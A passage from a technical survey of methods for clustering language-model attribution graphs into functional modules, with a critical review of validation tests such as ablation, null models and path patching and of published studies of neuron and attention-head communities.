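The harmonic mean explains only a little of the gap between ADAG's 0.1% and k-means' 14.4%, because a plain mean also reaches 0.1% at 16 clusters. With 64 clusters, the harmonic mean does worse than k-means unless the Laplacian is normalised. Most of the gain at 16 clusters seems to come from comparing neurons prompt by prompt, whereas k-means works on all the profiles joined into one long list.

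A silhouette score of 0.07 also means the clusters barely separate. Every method in the comparison starts from attribution profiles, so the results don't show whether clustering profiles works better than clustering the edges of the graph.

The ablations are more informative. Arora and colleagues divided the neurons into 64 clusters and, on the Dallas prompt, set each active cluster to zero in turn. Normally the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the cluster that ADAG labels "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Without the cluster "capital city first token", the model gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4%, apparently because it still identified the state but no longer continued to the capital. Removing an inhibitory cluster, "not[southern capitals]", raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

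Of the 25 clusters that Arora and colleagues list for this prompt, 22 changed the probability of "Austin" by less than three percentage points. This is partly expected, since many of them have labels about other states, such as "Hawaii Hilo". These clusters are a rough, unmatched control.

Results for two other states are less clear. Removing "capital city first token" on the California prompt changed the answer from "Sacramento" to "California", as expected. But removing "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, so the California cluster is much less important than the Texas one. The model apparently gets the Georgia prompt wrong, since it still gives "Georgia" about 63% and "Atlanta" about 34% when an irrelevant cluster is removed. Removing a cluster labelled "state name bias" put "Atlanta" ahead, by 43.6% to 34.0%, which is good evidence for that label.

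ADAG also labels the clusters. One language model describes a cluster's inputs or outputs, and another predicts the actual profile from the description. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles. Arora and colleagues tested this on eight hand-made supernodes from the Dallas circuit. For inputs, the model's descriptions scored 0.774 on average, compared with 0.779 for a human expert's. For outputs, the model's scored 0.812 and the expert's 0.648. The test favours the model, because it had 20 attempts at each description and only the best one counted.

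### Grouping by meaning

A simpler approach ignores the graph and groups units by what they seem to represent. Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. This costs about five cents on small graphs.

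The pipeline found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step prompts. In two of the other three, the graph contained features for that step but the pipeline missed them, and in the third, the graph contained none. Patel and colleagues also compared the pipeline's groups with human ones on 15 graphs. They gave a language model the description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, one of them from that supernode, and asked it to pick out the member. It picked correctly 66.6% of the time for human supernodes, 80.8% for automatic ones of similar size, and 22.1% for random groups. But this test measures whether a group has a clear theme, and the pipeline builds groups from the same kind of description that the test uses.

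Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline ignores each feature's layer, its token position and the flow of attribution. On arithmetic prompts, the pipeline's labels were too coarse to capture the structure other researchers have found.

A feature's description depends on which texts activate it most. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) instead tests each feature on four or five new prompts that resemble the original but vary its concepts. For the Dallas prompt, one of these is "A state in the United States is Texas". Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles, depending on where it is most active. A feature that peaks on the word "Texas" every time is a detector for that word. A feature in the later half of the network that peaks just before "Texas", on words such as "is", goes into a "say Texas" group. Features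 with the same role and the same name form a supernode.

For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, while the human annotation on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five. To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed one state's features and amplified another's, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for matched random features and 4.2% for features chosen only for their influence. In a smaller test where every swap had Dallas as its target, the automatic supernodes succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the human ones for 38.

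Results on other tasks varied widely. Swaps worked for 77.8% of pairs when the task was to name a book's author from one of its characters, 41.7% when it was to name a company's founder from a product, and 18.9% when it was to name a painter from a painting. The rules don't use the graph's edges, so the good results on capitals came from activations alone.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) combines groupings from many circuits for similar tasks. It compresses each circuit into supernodes, counts how often two features share a supernode, and clusters the features by that count. For prompts that continue a numbered sequence, one resulting group responds to an opening bracket and another to repeated context. A group that recurs across circuits is less likely to be an accident of one prompt, but it could still reflect a mistake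 that the compression makes every time.

### What the graph adds to labels

Features with similar labels can have different causal effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model the colour of grass and examined two features that are active on the word "green". The two features have similar top texts, promote similar tokens and lie in similar layers. Suppressing one of them changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left the answer unchanged.

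The two features' outgoing links explain why only one of them mattered in the earlier test. Goel and colleagues ranked these links by virtual weight, corrected for how often the features are active together. The feature that mattered connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, so the researchers also tested it on a prompt asking for the hex value of green. Suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

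A language model given only the descriptions would probably put both features in one "green" supernode. Ablating that supernode would change the answer about grass, which would seem to validate the whole group even though only one feature caused the change. Comparing the features' targets would separate them.

Goel and colleagues then checked whether this holds more generally. They collected ten sets of three to five similar-looking features. In each set, only one feature changes the model's answer when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each set. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

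| Information about each feature | Average rank score |
|---|---|
| Top activating texts | 0.457 |
| Texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream features helped much more than promoted tokens did, but even with all the information, the rankings were closer to guessing than to perfect. Ten sets is a small sample, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. The sets are deliberately hard, though, because they contain only features that the usual descriptions fail to tell apart.

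Clustering could also use both labels and edges. Arora and colleagues note that ADAG can take more kinds of evidence about each neuron, and the similarity of two neurons' descriptions would be an obvious addition. Two neurons would then need related meanings as well as matching inputs and outputs to be grouped together. This could separate successive steps of a pathway that have nearly the same attribution profile, such as a Texas neuron and a "say Austin" neuron. Birardi and Paulo's swaps would be a good test of whether the combined groups work better, since the test doesn't depend on how the groups were made.

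## Tests that a community is a working module

A community can look like a module because the random seed happened to produce it, because it follows the model's layers, or because its members are active at the same time without performing a shared function. Different tests rule out different explanations, and it makes sense to start with the tests that need only the graph, since they take little compute.

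| Test | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | An accident of the seed, prompts or pruning threshold |
| Score above a null | Structure that any graph with the same layers would have |
| Agreement with a known circuit | Groups unrelated to anything researchers have confirmed |
| Necessity and sufficiency | Units that are active together but don't affect the behaviour |
| Specificity | General damage to the model |
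| Prediction on new prompts | A group that fits only the prompts it came from |

### Tests that need only the graph

To test repeatability, researchers rerun the whole procedure with another seed, a fresh sample of prompts and a slightly different pruning threshold. The Jaccard index measures how much two versions of a group overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of members they share divided by the number that appear in either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) suggest resampling the prompts at least 100 times. They tentatively call a circuit stable if the average index between runs is above 0.8. Circuits from edge attribution patching averaged only 0.561 across three small models and three tasks. Changing the settings could lower the index further. For example, on one task, two reasonable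 ways of averaging scores and replacing activations gave circuits with an index of 0.086.

A threshold of 0.8 is strict for small groups. Supernodes made by hand have about five features each, and swapping one of the five lowers the index to 4/6, or 0.67. Repeatability also doesn't rule out systematic errors, since an algorithm that just divides the graph into layers will return the same groups every time.

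A null deals with that problem. The researcher clusters B random graphs and counts the number k that score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

The random graphs should keep the number of edges between each pair of layers, like the rewired copies described earlier. The researcher must also repeat every choice on them, including the search for the best number of groups. This test applies to the division that the algorithm found, whereas a clusterability test checks whether a graph has any groups at all.

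If researchers already know a circuit, they can measure agreement with the adjusted Rand index:

ARI = (S − E)/(M − E)

S is the number of pairs of nodes that share a group in both divisions. If P pairs share a group in one division and Q in the other, E is PQ divided by the number of all pairs, and M is (P + Q)/2. In the toy Dallas circuit, the pathway division scores 0.25 against the role division. Dividing the circuit into its three layers scores 0.35, because the index corrects for chance without taking layers into account. A better comparison shuffles the group labels among units in the same layer. The layer division would then score 0, because shuffling doesn't change it.

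Low agreement can also occur because the known circuit contains unnecessary edges. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, re-examined two well-known circuits in GPT-2 small. They could remove about half the edges from the circuit that compares years without making it less faithful to the model. They could remove about 20% from the other circuit, which completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

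### Necessity and sufficiency

A group is necessary if removing it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if keeping it while removing its rivals preserves the behaviour. Both are usually matters of degree, so Shi and colleagues compare a circuit C with random circuits R. Let F(C) be the average gap between the full model's score on a task and the score when only C is running. A small gap means that C reproduces the model well. Write C̄ for everything outside C. The decision rules are then:

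- C is sufficient if F(C) < F(R) with probability above q.
- C is partly necessary if F(C̄) > F(R̄) with probability above q.

Shi and colleagues set q to 0.9 and drew 100 random circuits. At the usual 5% significance level, a candidate has to beat at least 96 of them.

One study tested four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. A stricter test requires that the model's score without the circuit be statistically independent of the full model's score. Only the induction circuit passed. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated sequence (after "A B … A", predict "B").

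Removal alone can be a misleading test. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, replacing them throughout the model did less damage on two tasks than replacing them only in the known circuit. This didn't happen when they set activations to zero.

The sufficiency test needs adapting for communities because, unlike a circuit, a community usually doesn't run from input to output. If we kept only the two Texas features of the toy circuit, they would have no input. One solution is to remove only the other units in the same layers as the community. Another is to swap the community's content and see whether the answer changes as predicted, as in the swap from Texas to California.

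Swapping features to produce a specific new answer is a more demanding test than suppressing the original answer. Birardi and Paulo found that in three of four question types, intervening on random features matched for number and layer suppressed the original answer more than intervening on the labelled supernodes did. But the random features rarely produced the intended new answer. A lower score for the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a group does a particular job.

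### Communities of attention heads under ablation

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) clustered attention heads in three language models and tested the resulting communities by ablation. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the 64 expert MLPs in each layer.

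For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight of every head at one position, and marked the head as "on" if that weight was above the head's own median. Xu then fitted a statistical model to estimate how strongly each head's state depended on every other head's, given all the rest. Xu made these strengths symmetric, dropped their signs and ran ordinary spectral clustering. The graph is therefore undirected, and its edges show which heads vary together.

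Xu used one batch of artificial repeated sequences and one of natural text. In each test, Xu chose one community, set its heads to zero and compared the effect with that of five random sets of the same size:

z = (effect of the community − mean effect of the controls) / standard deviation of the controls

To pass, a community had to raise the loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct token) and lower both accuracy and the correct token's logit when ablated. The effect on at least one metric had to differ clearly from that of the controls, and at most one control could match the community's effect on loss.

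| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Mean for controls | z, loss | z, accuracy | z, logit | Xu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, repeated | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | 1.83 | −1.97 | −2.68 | Pass |
| Pythia, repeated | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | 2.05 | −1.16 | −2.06 | Weak pass |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | 36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 | Pass |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | 1.95 | −9.9 | −52.5 | Pass |
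| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −5.64 | −0.22 | −2.97 | Fail |

**The choice of metric.** For Pythia on natural text, the same ablation scores 1.95 standard deviations when measured by loss and 52.5 when measured by logit. Xu attributes the difference to later layers rebuilding much of what the community contributed, and recommends the logit as the main metric.

The 52.5 mostly measures a shift that has no effect on the model's predictions. The loss is the log of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the correct token's logit. The correct logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by only 0.05, so the log-sum must have fallen by 2.95. Almost all of the drop was therefore shared with the competing tokens, and lowering every logit equally doesn't change any probability. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is much better evidence that these heads matter.

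When Xu clustered the heads of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on natural text, the clusters did not match known types of head (adjusted Rand index 0.006). Xu then split the texts into four sets by how the router had handled them and clustered the heads separately on each set. In one set of 637 texts, the index rose to 0.191. For comparison, Xu split the texts into four sets at random ten times and took the highest index each time. These indices had a mean of 0.085 and a standard deviation of 0.035, so the real result was 3.05 standard deviations above the random mean.

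Removing a community from this clustering nevertheless improved the loss, by 0.65 on those 637 texts and by 1.25 on the others. Xu concludes that clustering only yields candidate circuits, which need to be confirmed by ablation. That seems right, but the comparison with the null was not strong evidence for this community, because it measured how well the whole clustering matched the known types, and only 2 of the community's 22 heads had a known type.

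Xu also suggests that these heads mostly add noise. Alternatively, the model may have been confidently wrong on many texts, so anything that made it less confident would lower the loss. The loss on the other texts was 7.65, which is very high for natural text, and removing the heads changed accuracy by less than two percentage points in either set.

With five controls, the p-value can't go below 1/6, even if the community has a larger effect than all of them. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls. The z-scores are also unreliable, because five values give a poor estimate of the spread. If the effects of random sets follow a normal distribution, a sixth random set would have a 5% chance of a z-score above about 2.3. Pythia's community on repeated sequences doesn't exceed this threshold on any of the three metrics, and OLMo's exceeds it only on the logit.

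The very large scores all come from natural text, where Xu doesn't describe matching the controls by layer. The communities in those tests were in the first two layers of OLMo and the first four of Pythia, and early heads may matter more than later ones. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gives some reason to think that matching wouldn't have reversed the result. Huang removed heads from GPT-2 small one at a time. Removing one of five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads in 1,000 random sets of five and 0.051 for heads in 1,000 sets matched by layer.

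Xu used the known types of head to choose the number of clusters and to help pick the community to test. The random controls were chosen without them, so a pass doesn't show whether the important heads were found through the clustering or the known types. Heads of the same types from other clusters would have been a better control. This is less of a concern for Pythia on natural text, where at least six of the nine heads had no known type.

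A more basic problem with the repeated sequences is that OLMo predicted the right token only 1% of the time before any ablation, so the test was for a module behind a task the model could barely do.

Xu also used versions of the models saved during training to check whether a head's attention pattern is a good sign of its function. In OLMo after 2 billion tokens, the heads that would later attend to the first token didn't yet do so, but removing them already lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than the controls did. In Pythia after 1 billion tokens, heads that clearly attended to the previous token could be removed without damage. These tests also used only five controls, but they suggest that similar attention patterns are not enough to establish a shared function.

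### How ablation can mislead

**Redundancy.** A group can do an important job and still fail a necessity test because other units take over. GPT-2 small has three heads that copy the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight other heads act as backups. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

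Their method finds backups by measuring how much more a head matters once the main group S is gone:

growth(u) = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u alone

If we pick one known backup and one other head at random, this score ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that leaves S in place. The control is also worth copying. It used the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that best matched S in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these instead of S gave only 40%, so the score depends on which heads are missing as well as on how badly the model is damaged.

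For two communities, Moradi (2025), in *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI*, defines a similar quantity called synergy, where Δ is the damage from removing a group:

Syn(A, B) = Δ(A ∪ B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Moradi proposed the synergy measure for groups of variables in tabular data, but it applies directly to circuits. In the toy circuit, the Texas pair and the "say a capital" pair have a synergy of 0 because their effects add. Dallas and the Texas pair have a synergy of −2 because they are successive steps, and removing either one stops the signal. Backups have positive synergy. As another check, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the circuit and reruns the whole search to see whether a replacement turns up.

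**The strength of the ablation.** Backups may not really switch on when the main group disappears. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them push against the main signal all the time, and that this opposition fades when the signal does. They varied the signal gradually in four models that were judging whether statements are true. For 68 of 81 later units, the contribution to the answer followed a straight line:

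contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal and −1 for the signal from a statement with the opposite answer. The value of γ was negative for 52 of the 68 units, meaning they work against the signal. Setting a neuron to zero, to its mean or to its value on another prompt gives different values of λ, so these ablations aren't interchangeable. Testing a community at several values of λ would show whether the result depends on the choice of ablation.

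**Unnatural activations.** Interventions other than setting units to zero can also put the model into an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc. Taking one neuron's value from one prompt and the other's from another can give a point outside the disc, at 1.41 times the radius from the centre. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it is a serious problem if the unnatural state activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, because the intervention can then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

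This risk is greater with strong interventions, such as Birardi and Paulo's swaps, which start by amplifying features 20-fold. The type of replacement can also change the conclusions. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), some gradient-based methods for finding important units did well when the other units took their values from another prompt, but much worse when those units were set to zero. The evidence for a community is stronger if it passes with both kinds of replacement.

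Removing a large enough part of a model impairs everything it does, whether or not that part is a module. Removing Xu's 25-head community raised the loss by 2.69, but removing random sets of 25 heads from the same layers still raised it by 1.47. Controls therefore have to match the community in size and layers, which isn't always possible. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), some layers had so few heads outside the community that the controls had to include some of its members.

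A useful extra control is to ablate a candidate that failed an earlier test, as *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) does. If that also changes the behaviour, the intervention is probably damaging the model generally.

Huang found a bug in existing code that was supposed to switch off one head but did so after the model had already mixed the heads' outputs. The effects it measured correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the buggy and correct versions shared none of their top five heads.

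### One behaviour, and new prompts

A group can beat its controls and still be something the model needs for everything. To test specificity, Huang subtracts the damage on another task from the damage on the target task:

specificity(C) = Δ(target task) − Δ(other task)

The researcher calculates the same difference for random groups, then applies the p-value formula above. Huang's five heads were selected for a copying task, with arithmetic as the other task. Their difference was 0.139, compared with an average of 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). A larger run, planned in advance, gave a difference of 0.056 (p = 0.274). The heads clearly matter for copying, but there is little evidence that their effect is specific to copying.

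Arithmetic was a poor comparison task because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right. Log-probabilities can still fall on a task the model fails, but the model may have no working mechanism to damage. A better comparison for a Texas community would be asking for another state's capital, which the model can do and which uses many of the same units.

Testing a group on the prompts that produced it is circular, because the group may fit peculiarities of those prompts. Huang avoided this by selecting heads on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves, with a correlation of 0.974. But every prompt had the same form, so this shows only that the result holds for new words in that form.

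Xu found and tested each community on the same texts. Doing so is less circular than choosing heads by their ablation effects, because the clustering used only attention weights. However, the communities depended heavily on the batch. The adjusted Rand index between clusterings of the same model on repeated sequences and on natural text was between 0.00 and 0.15.

The most convincing test would be to predict in advance which prompts removing a community will affect. If a community from the Dallas prompt represents Texas, removing it should damage the answer when the prompt mentions Houston but not when it mentions Oakland. Researchers could list both kinds of prompt beforehand, subtract the average damage on the second kind from the average on the first, and require the difference to be larger than it is for 95% of matched random groups.

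### What a directed method must also show

A community could pass all of these tests even if edge direction did not help to find it, as Xu's undirected graph shows. To show that direction helps, a directed method also has to find better communities than clustering the symmetrised version of the same graph does. A fair comparison would use the same nodes, weights and number of groups, tune both methods equally, and test both sets of communities on the same new prompts.

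For each prompt, let d be the damage from removing the directed method's community minus the average damage from removing its matched controls, and let u be the same quantity for the symmetrised version. The directed method performs better if the average of d − u across prompts is higher than in at least 95% of trials in which the researcher randomly flips the sign of each prompt's difference. No published study seems to have made this comparison on attribution graphs.

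A proof that a method ignores direction can't replace ablation, because the method may still find the right groups. Dahlem and colleagues showed that an existing hallucination detector can't register the direction of attention, but they didn't run the detector, because their theorem holds however well it performs. In the toy circuit, the directed and symmetrised matrices give the same five groups when we keep both members of each pair of eigenvalues, so no ablation could tell the methods apart. Tests should therefore focus on units that the two methods put in different groups. They should also include a symmetrised method with a layered null model, since the layer labels already give the direction of every edge.

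The directed method must also show that interventions travel between modules in the direction it claims. Path patching can test this by changing only what one component passes to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the effect of an edge from i to j as

s(i→j) = score of the normal run − score with only that edge's signal replaced

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends this to a set of senders and a set of receivers, with other units frozen, which is the form needed to test modules. If module A drives module B, changing A should affect B more than it affects random groups of the same size in B's layers. The inhibition experiments on Claude's Dallas circuit followed this pattern.

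The reverse check, that changing B doesn't affect A, is informative only when the two modules' layers overlap. If B is entirely in later layers than A, the check always passes, because a later layer can't influence an earlier one. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) similarly leaves out a reverse test because a token can't attend to later tokens.

Path patching is also needed to distinguish a chain from a shortcut. Suppose the toy circuit includes the direct edge from Dallas to Austin. Silencing Dallas lowers Austin's input by 3, which *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) calls the total effect. Replacing only the signal from Dallas to the Texas features lowers it by 2, and replacing only the direct signal lowers it by 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that ordinary patching can't distinguish a module that passes on a signal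 from one that only boosts or cancels a signal taking another route.

In a real model, these effects may not simply add up. Researchers can put a corrupted signal into a normal run (noising) or a normal signal into a corrupted run (denoising). *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that the two measure different things when components interact. If either of two modules is enough to produce the answer, noising one has no effect, while denoising it fully restores the answer. If both are necessary, the pattern reverses. An arrow between modules that appears in only one of the two tests may still be real, but the missing effect suggests another module is involved.

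## What clustering has found in language models

Nobody seems to have run a directed clustering method on a language model's attribution graph. Searches of arXiv on 6 December 2026 for Infomap, the map equation and the magnetic Laplacian found no such study. The closest was Noël's work, which uses the magnetic Laplacian to compare eigenvalues of attention graphs but doesn't form clusters. These searches could have missed a study that uses directed modularity or the Hermitian adjacency matrix, or one that appeared only on a blog or forum.

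Most researchers who group the nodes of attribution graphs don't cluster the edges. Arora and colleagues cluster a symmetric matrix of similarities between attribution profiles, and Patel and colleagues have a language model sort features by meaning.

### A spectral method of uncertain direction

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) does cluster the edges. It divides an attribution graph into groups, then merges those into larger groups, so that a search for a circuit can skip many features at once. The nodes are transcoder features, and each edge's weight is the source feature's activation times a gradient. Edges run from one layer to the next, so the graph starts out directed.

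To form the groups, they use ordinary spectral clustering with the normalised Laplacian

L = I − D^−½ A D^−½

where A is the adjacency matrix and D holds each node's total edge weight. They take the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. If A were still feed-forward, every eigenvalue of L would be 1, so there would be no smallest ones to choose. Presumably they symmetrised the graph first, but they don't say how, and they don't say what they did with negative weights.

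The paper is weak evidence that the groups are modules. Uddin and colleagues ablate features only to test the final circuits, and never ablate a whole group. Without the hierarchy, the circuits preserved 89% of the model's accuracy on arithmetic instead of 91%, and 81% on factual questions instead of 85%. Uddin and colleagues define modularity as the weight inside groups divided by the weight between them. This ratio ranges from 0.55 to 0.78 for language tasks, which would mean more weight runs between the groups than within them.

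Some of the other numbers are hard to believe. Uddin and colleagues report an exhaustive search of GPT-2 small that took four hours and returned 47 nodes. Those 47 nodes alone have 2⁴⁷ subsets, about 140 trillion, and testing them all in four hours would take nearly ten billion runs per second. The task was addition modulo 113, and they scored the circuit by dividing its accuracy by the full model's. They don't give the full model's accuracy, which may well be close to zero, since GPT-2 small got none of the sums right in Huang's test. They give a margin of ±2.3% in the abstract but leave confidence intervals to future work in the conclusion. The code is available only on request.

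### Three undirected graphs

Better evidence comes from three studies that grouped units by undirected methods and then intervened on the groups. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) clustered neurons. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Richard Wang) clustered attention heads. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) grouped learned features.

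| Study | Model | What an edge measures | Where direction is lost | Grouping method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | How often two neurons matter for the same prediction | The edges never had one | Leiden |
| Wang | GPT-2 small | How well a later head can read what an earlier one writes | Just before clustering | Louvain |
| Deng and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Whether features in successive layers are active on the same tokens | In the definition of a group | Connected components |

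### Neurons that matter for the same predictions

Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that recur in ordinary text, without choosing a behaviour in advance. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about half a million aimed at particular behaviours, such as writing code. For each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron at the last token. The score is the absolute value of the neuron's activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

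An edge connects two neurons if they appear on this list together at least eight standard deviations more often than expected from their individual frequencies. Shilov and colleagues clustered the graph with Leiden and the Constant Potts Model at six density thresholds, pooled the results, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They left out 17 "always on" neurons that appear on the list for more than a fifth of prompts.

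They then tested the communities on another ten million prompts. A community explains a prompt if there is a set of layers in which all of the following hold:

- Removing the community's neurons changes the prediction a lot.
- Removing all the MLP neurons except the always-on ones also changes it a lot.
- Removing all the MLP neurons except the always-on ones and the community's changes it only a little.

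The second condition is needed because any group would look sufficient in a layer that has no effect on the answer. The measure of change is the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when they are the same. "A lot" means at least 0.7 and "a little" means at most 0.2. If the model was originally certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 would mean that token's probability fell to about 50%, and 0.2 would mean it fell to about 82%.

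At least one community explained at least one layer on 10.3% of the prompts. A single community explained four or more layers on 8.7% of prompts, and twelve or more on 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons were enough for 6.7% of prompts. The best single density threshold reached only 5.7%, so no one threshold seems to suit groups of every size.

A prompt counts toward these percentages even if the community accounts only for what one layer's neurons do at the last token, while all the attention heads and the other layers work as usual. So the result doesn't mean that the communities fully explain a tenth of the model's predictions.

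Random groups can also pass, because there are thousands of communities and each can pass in any combination of its layers. To measure how often this happens, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, which preserves each community's size and layers and the number of communities each neuron belongs to. In a separate run with one million prompts, the real communities explained 9.9% of prompts, clearly more than chance, but the shuffled ones still explained 2.9%, almost a third as many.

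How they scored neurons mattered just as much. When they ranked neurons by activation alone and ignored the gradient, coverage fell to between 2.5% and 2.7%, slightly below that of the shuffled communities. This suggests that graphs based only on which units are active together, such as the one Xu used for attention heads, may work poorly.

### What the neuron communities do

A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities by function, using examples of the model's predictions with and without each community. The labels give a rough picture of what the communities do, though some may be wrong.

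| Function | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular word | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Finishing a split word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

One community promotes "each" when the next words should be "each other", and another determines whether "is" or "are" follows "there". Most of the communities help select the next word in this way, and few resemble the Dallas circuit, where one fact leads to another. The restriction to the last token probably contributes to this, because a step such as finding Texas can happen at an earlier token, as it did in *MicroLens*.

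The table also shows that grouping by meaning can leave out grammar and formatting. Patel and colleagues forbid their language model from creating groups for grammatical or structural patterns "under any circumstances", but grammar and formatting together make up over a third of the prompts that the neuron communities explain.

### Six neurons for "an"

After "an", the best-tested community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel. The full community passed on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which end in "an". Shilov and colleagues then drew 8,000 new prompts that end in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them, and intervened on six of the community's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

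Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When the researchers kept those six, plus four that are always on, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was only 0.053. Removing the six made little difference for a few prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an example".

Six random neurons had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because nearly any six of 86,016 neurons will be irrelevant to a given word. Six other high-scoring neurons would have been a stronger control. Even so, the community performs its labeled function on prompts chosen independently of it, which makes it one of the clearest cases of a module found by clustering in a language model.

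Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in the same layers, which gave a median of 3.15. One explanation is that the other neurons favour words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 subsets on 100 prompts where the community had passed. They kept the always-on neurons and removed everything else in those layers.

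| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron produces most of the community's effect on its own, but the other five can replace it almost perfectly. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. If they had tested the neurons one at a time, none of the six would have seemed necessary. But in a community that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

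The neurons in layers 5 and 12 nearly restore the prediction without the one in layer 14, so they must have another route to the output. If the neurons formed a single chain ending in layer 14, removing the last one would cut off the rest.

### What direction could add to the neuron graph

Edges based on co-occurrence are undirected, so ignoring direction loses no information. The method groups neurons by role, or at least by a shared effect on the prediction. It also avoids the problem with standard null models, because any two neurons, even in the same layer, can matter for the same prompt.

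A directed version would need different edge weights, such as the average attribution from each neuron to each later one over the same prompts. If the six "an" neurons mostly act on the output directly, the edges between them would be weak. Density or flow methods would then probably split the group, even though it has passed its tests, while a role-based method should keep it together.

Edge direction would be more useful for communities that may work in steps. One community of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 supports multiplication, and a directed graph might show which neurons read the numbers and which produce the digits. Shilov and colleagues expect some communities to be circuits with successive steps and others to repeat one simple signal across layers, but they haven't worked out which are which.

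### Attention heads that can read one another

Wang's graph comes from the model's weights alone, so its edges describe which heads could communicate, and no prompt is involved. For an earlier head with write matrix W and a later head with read matrix R, the strength of the connection is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

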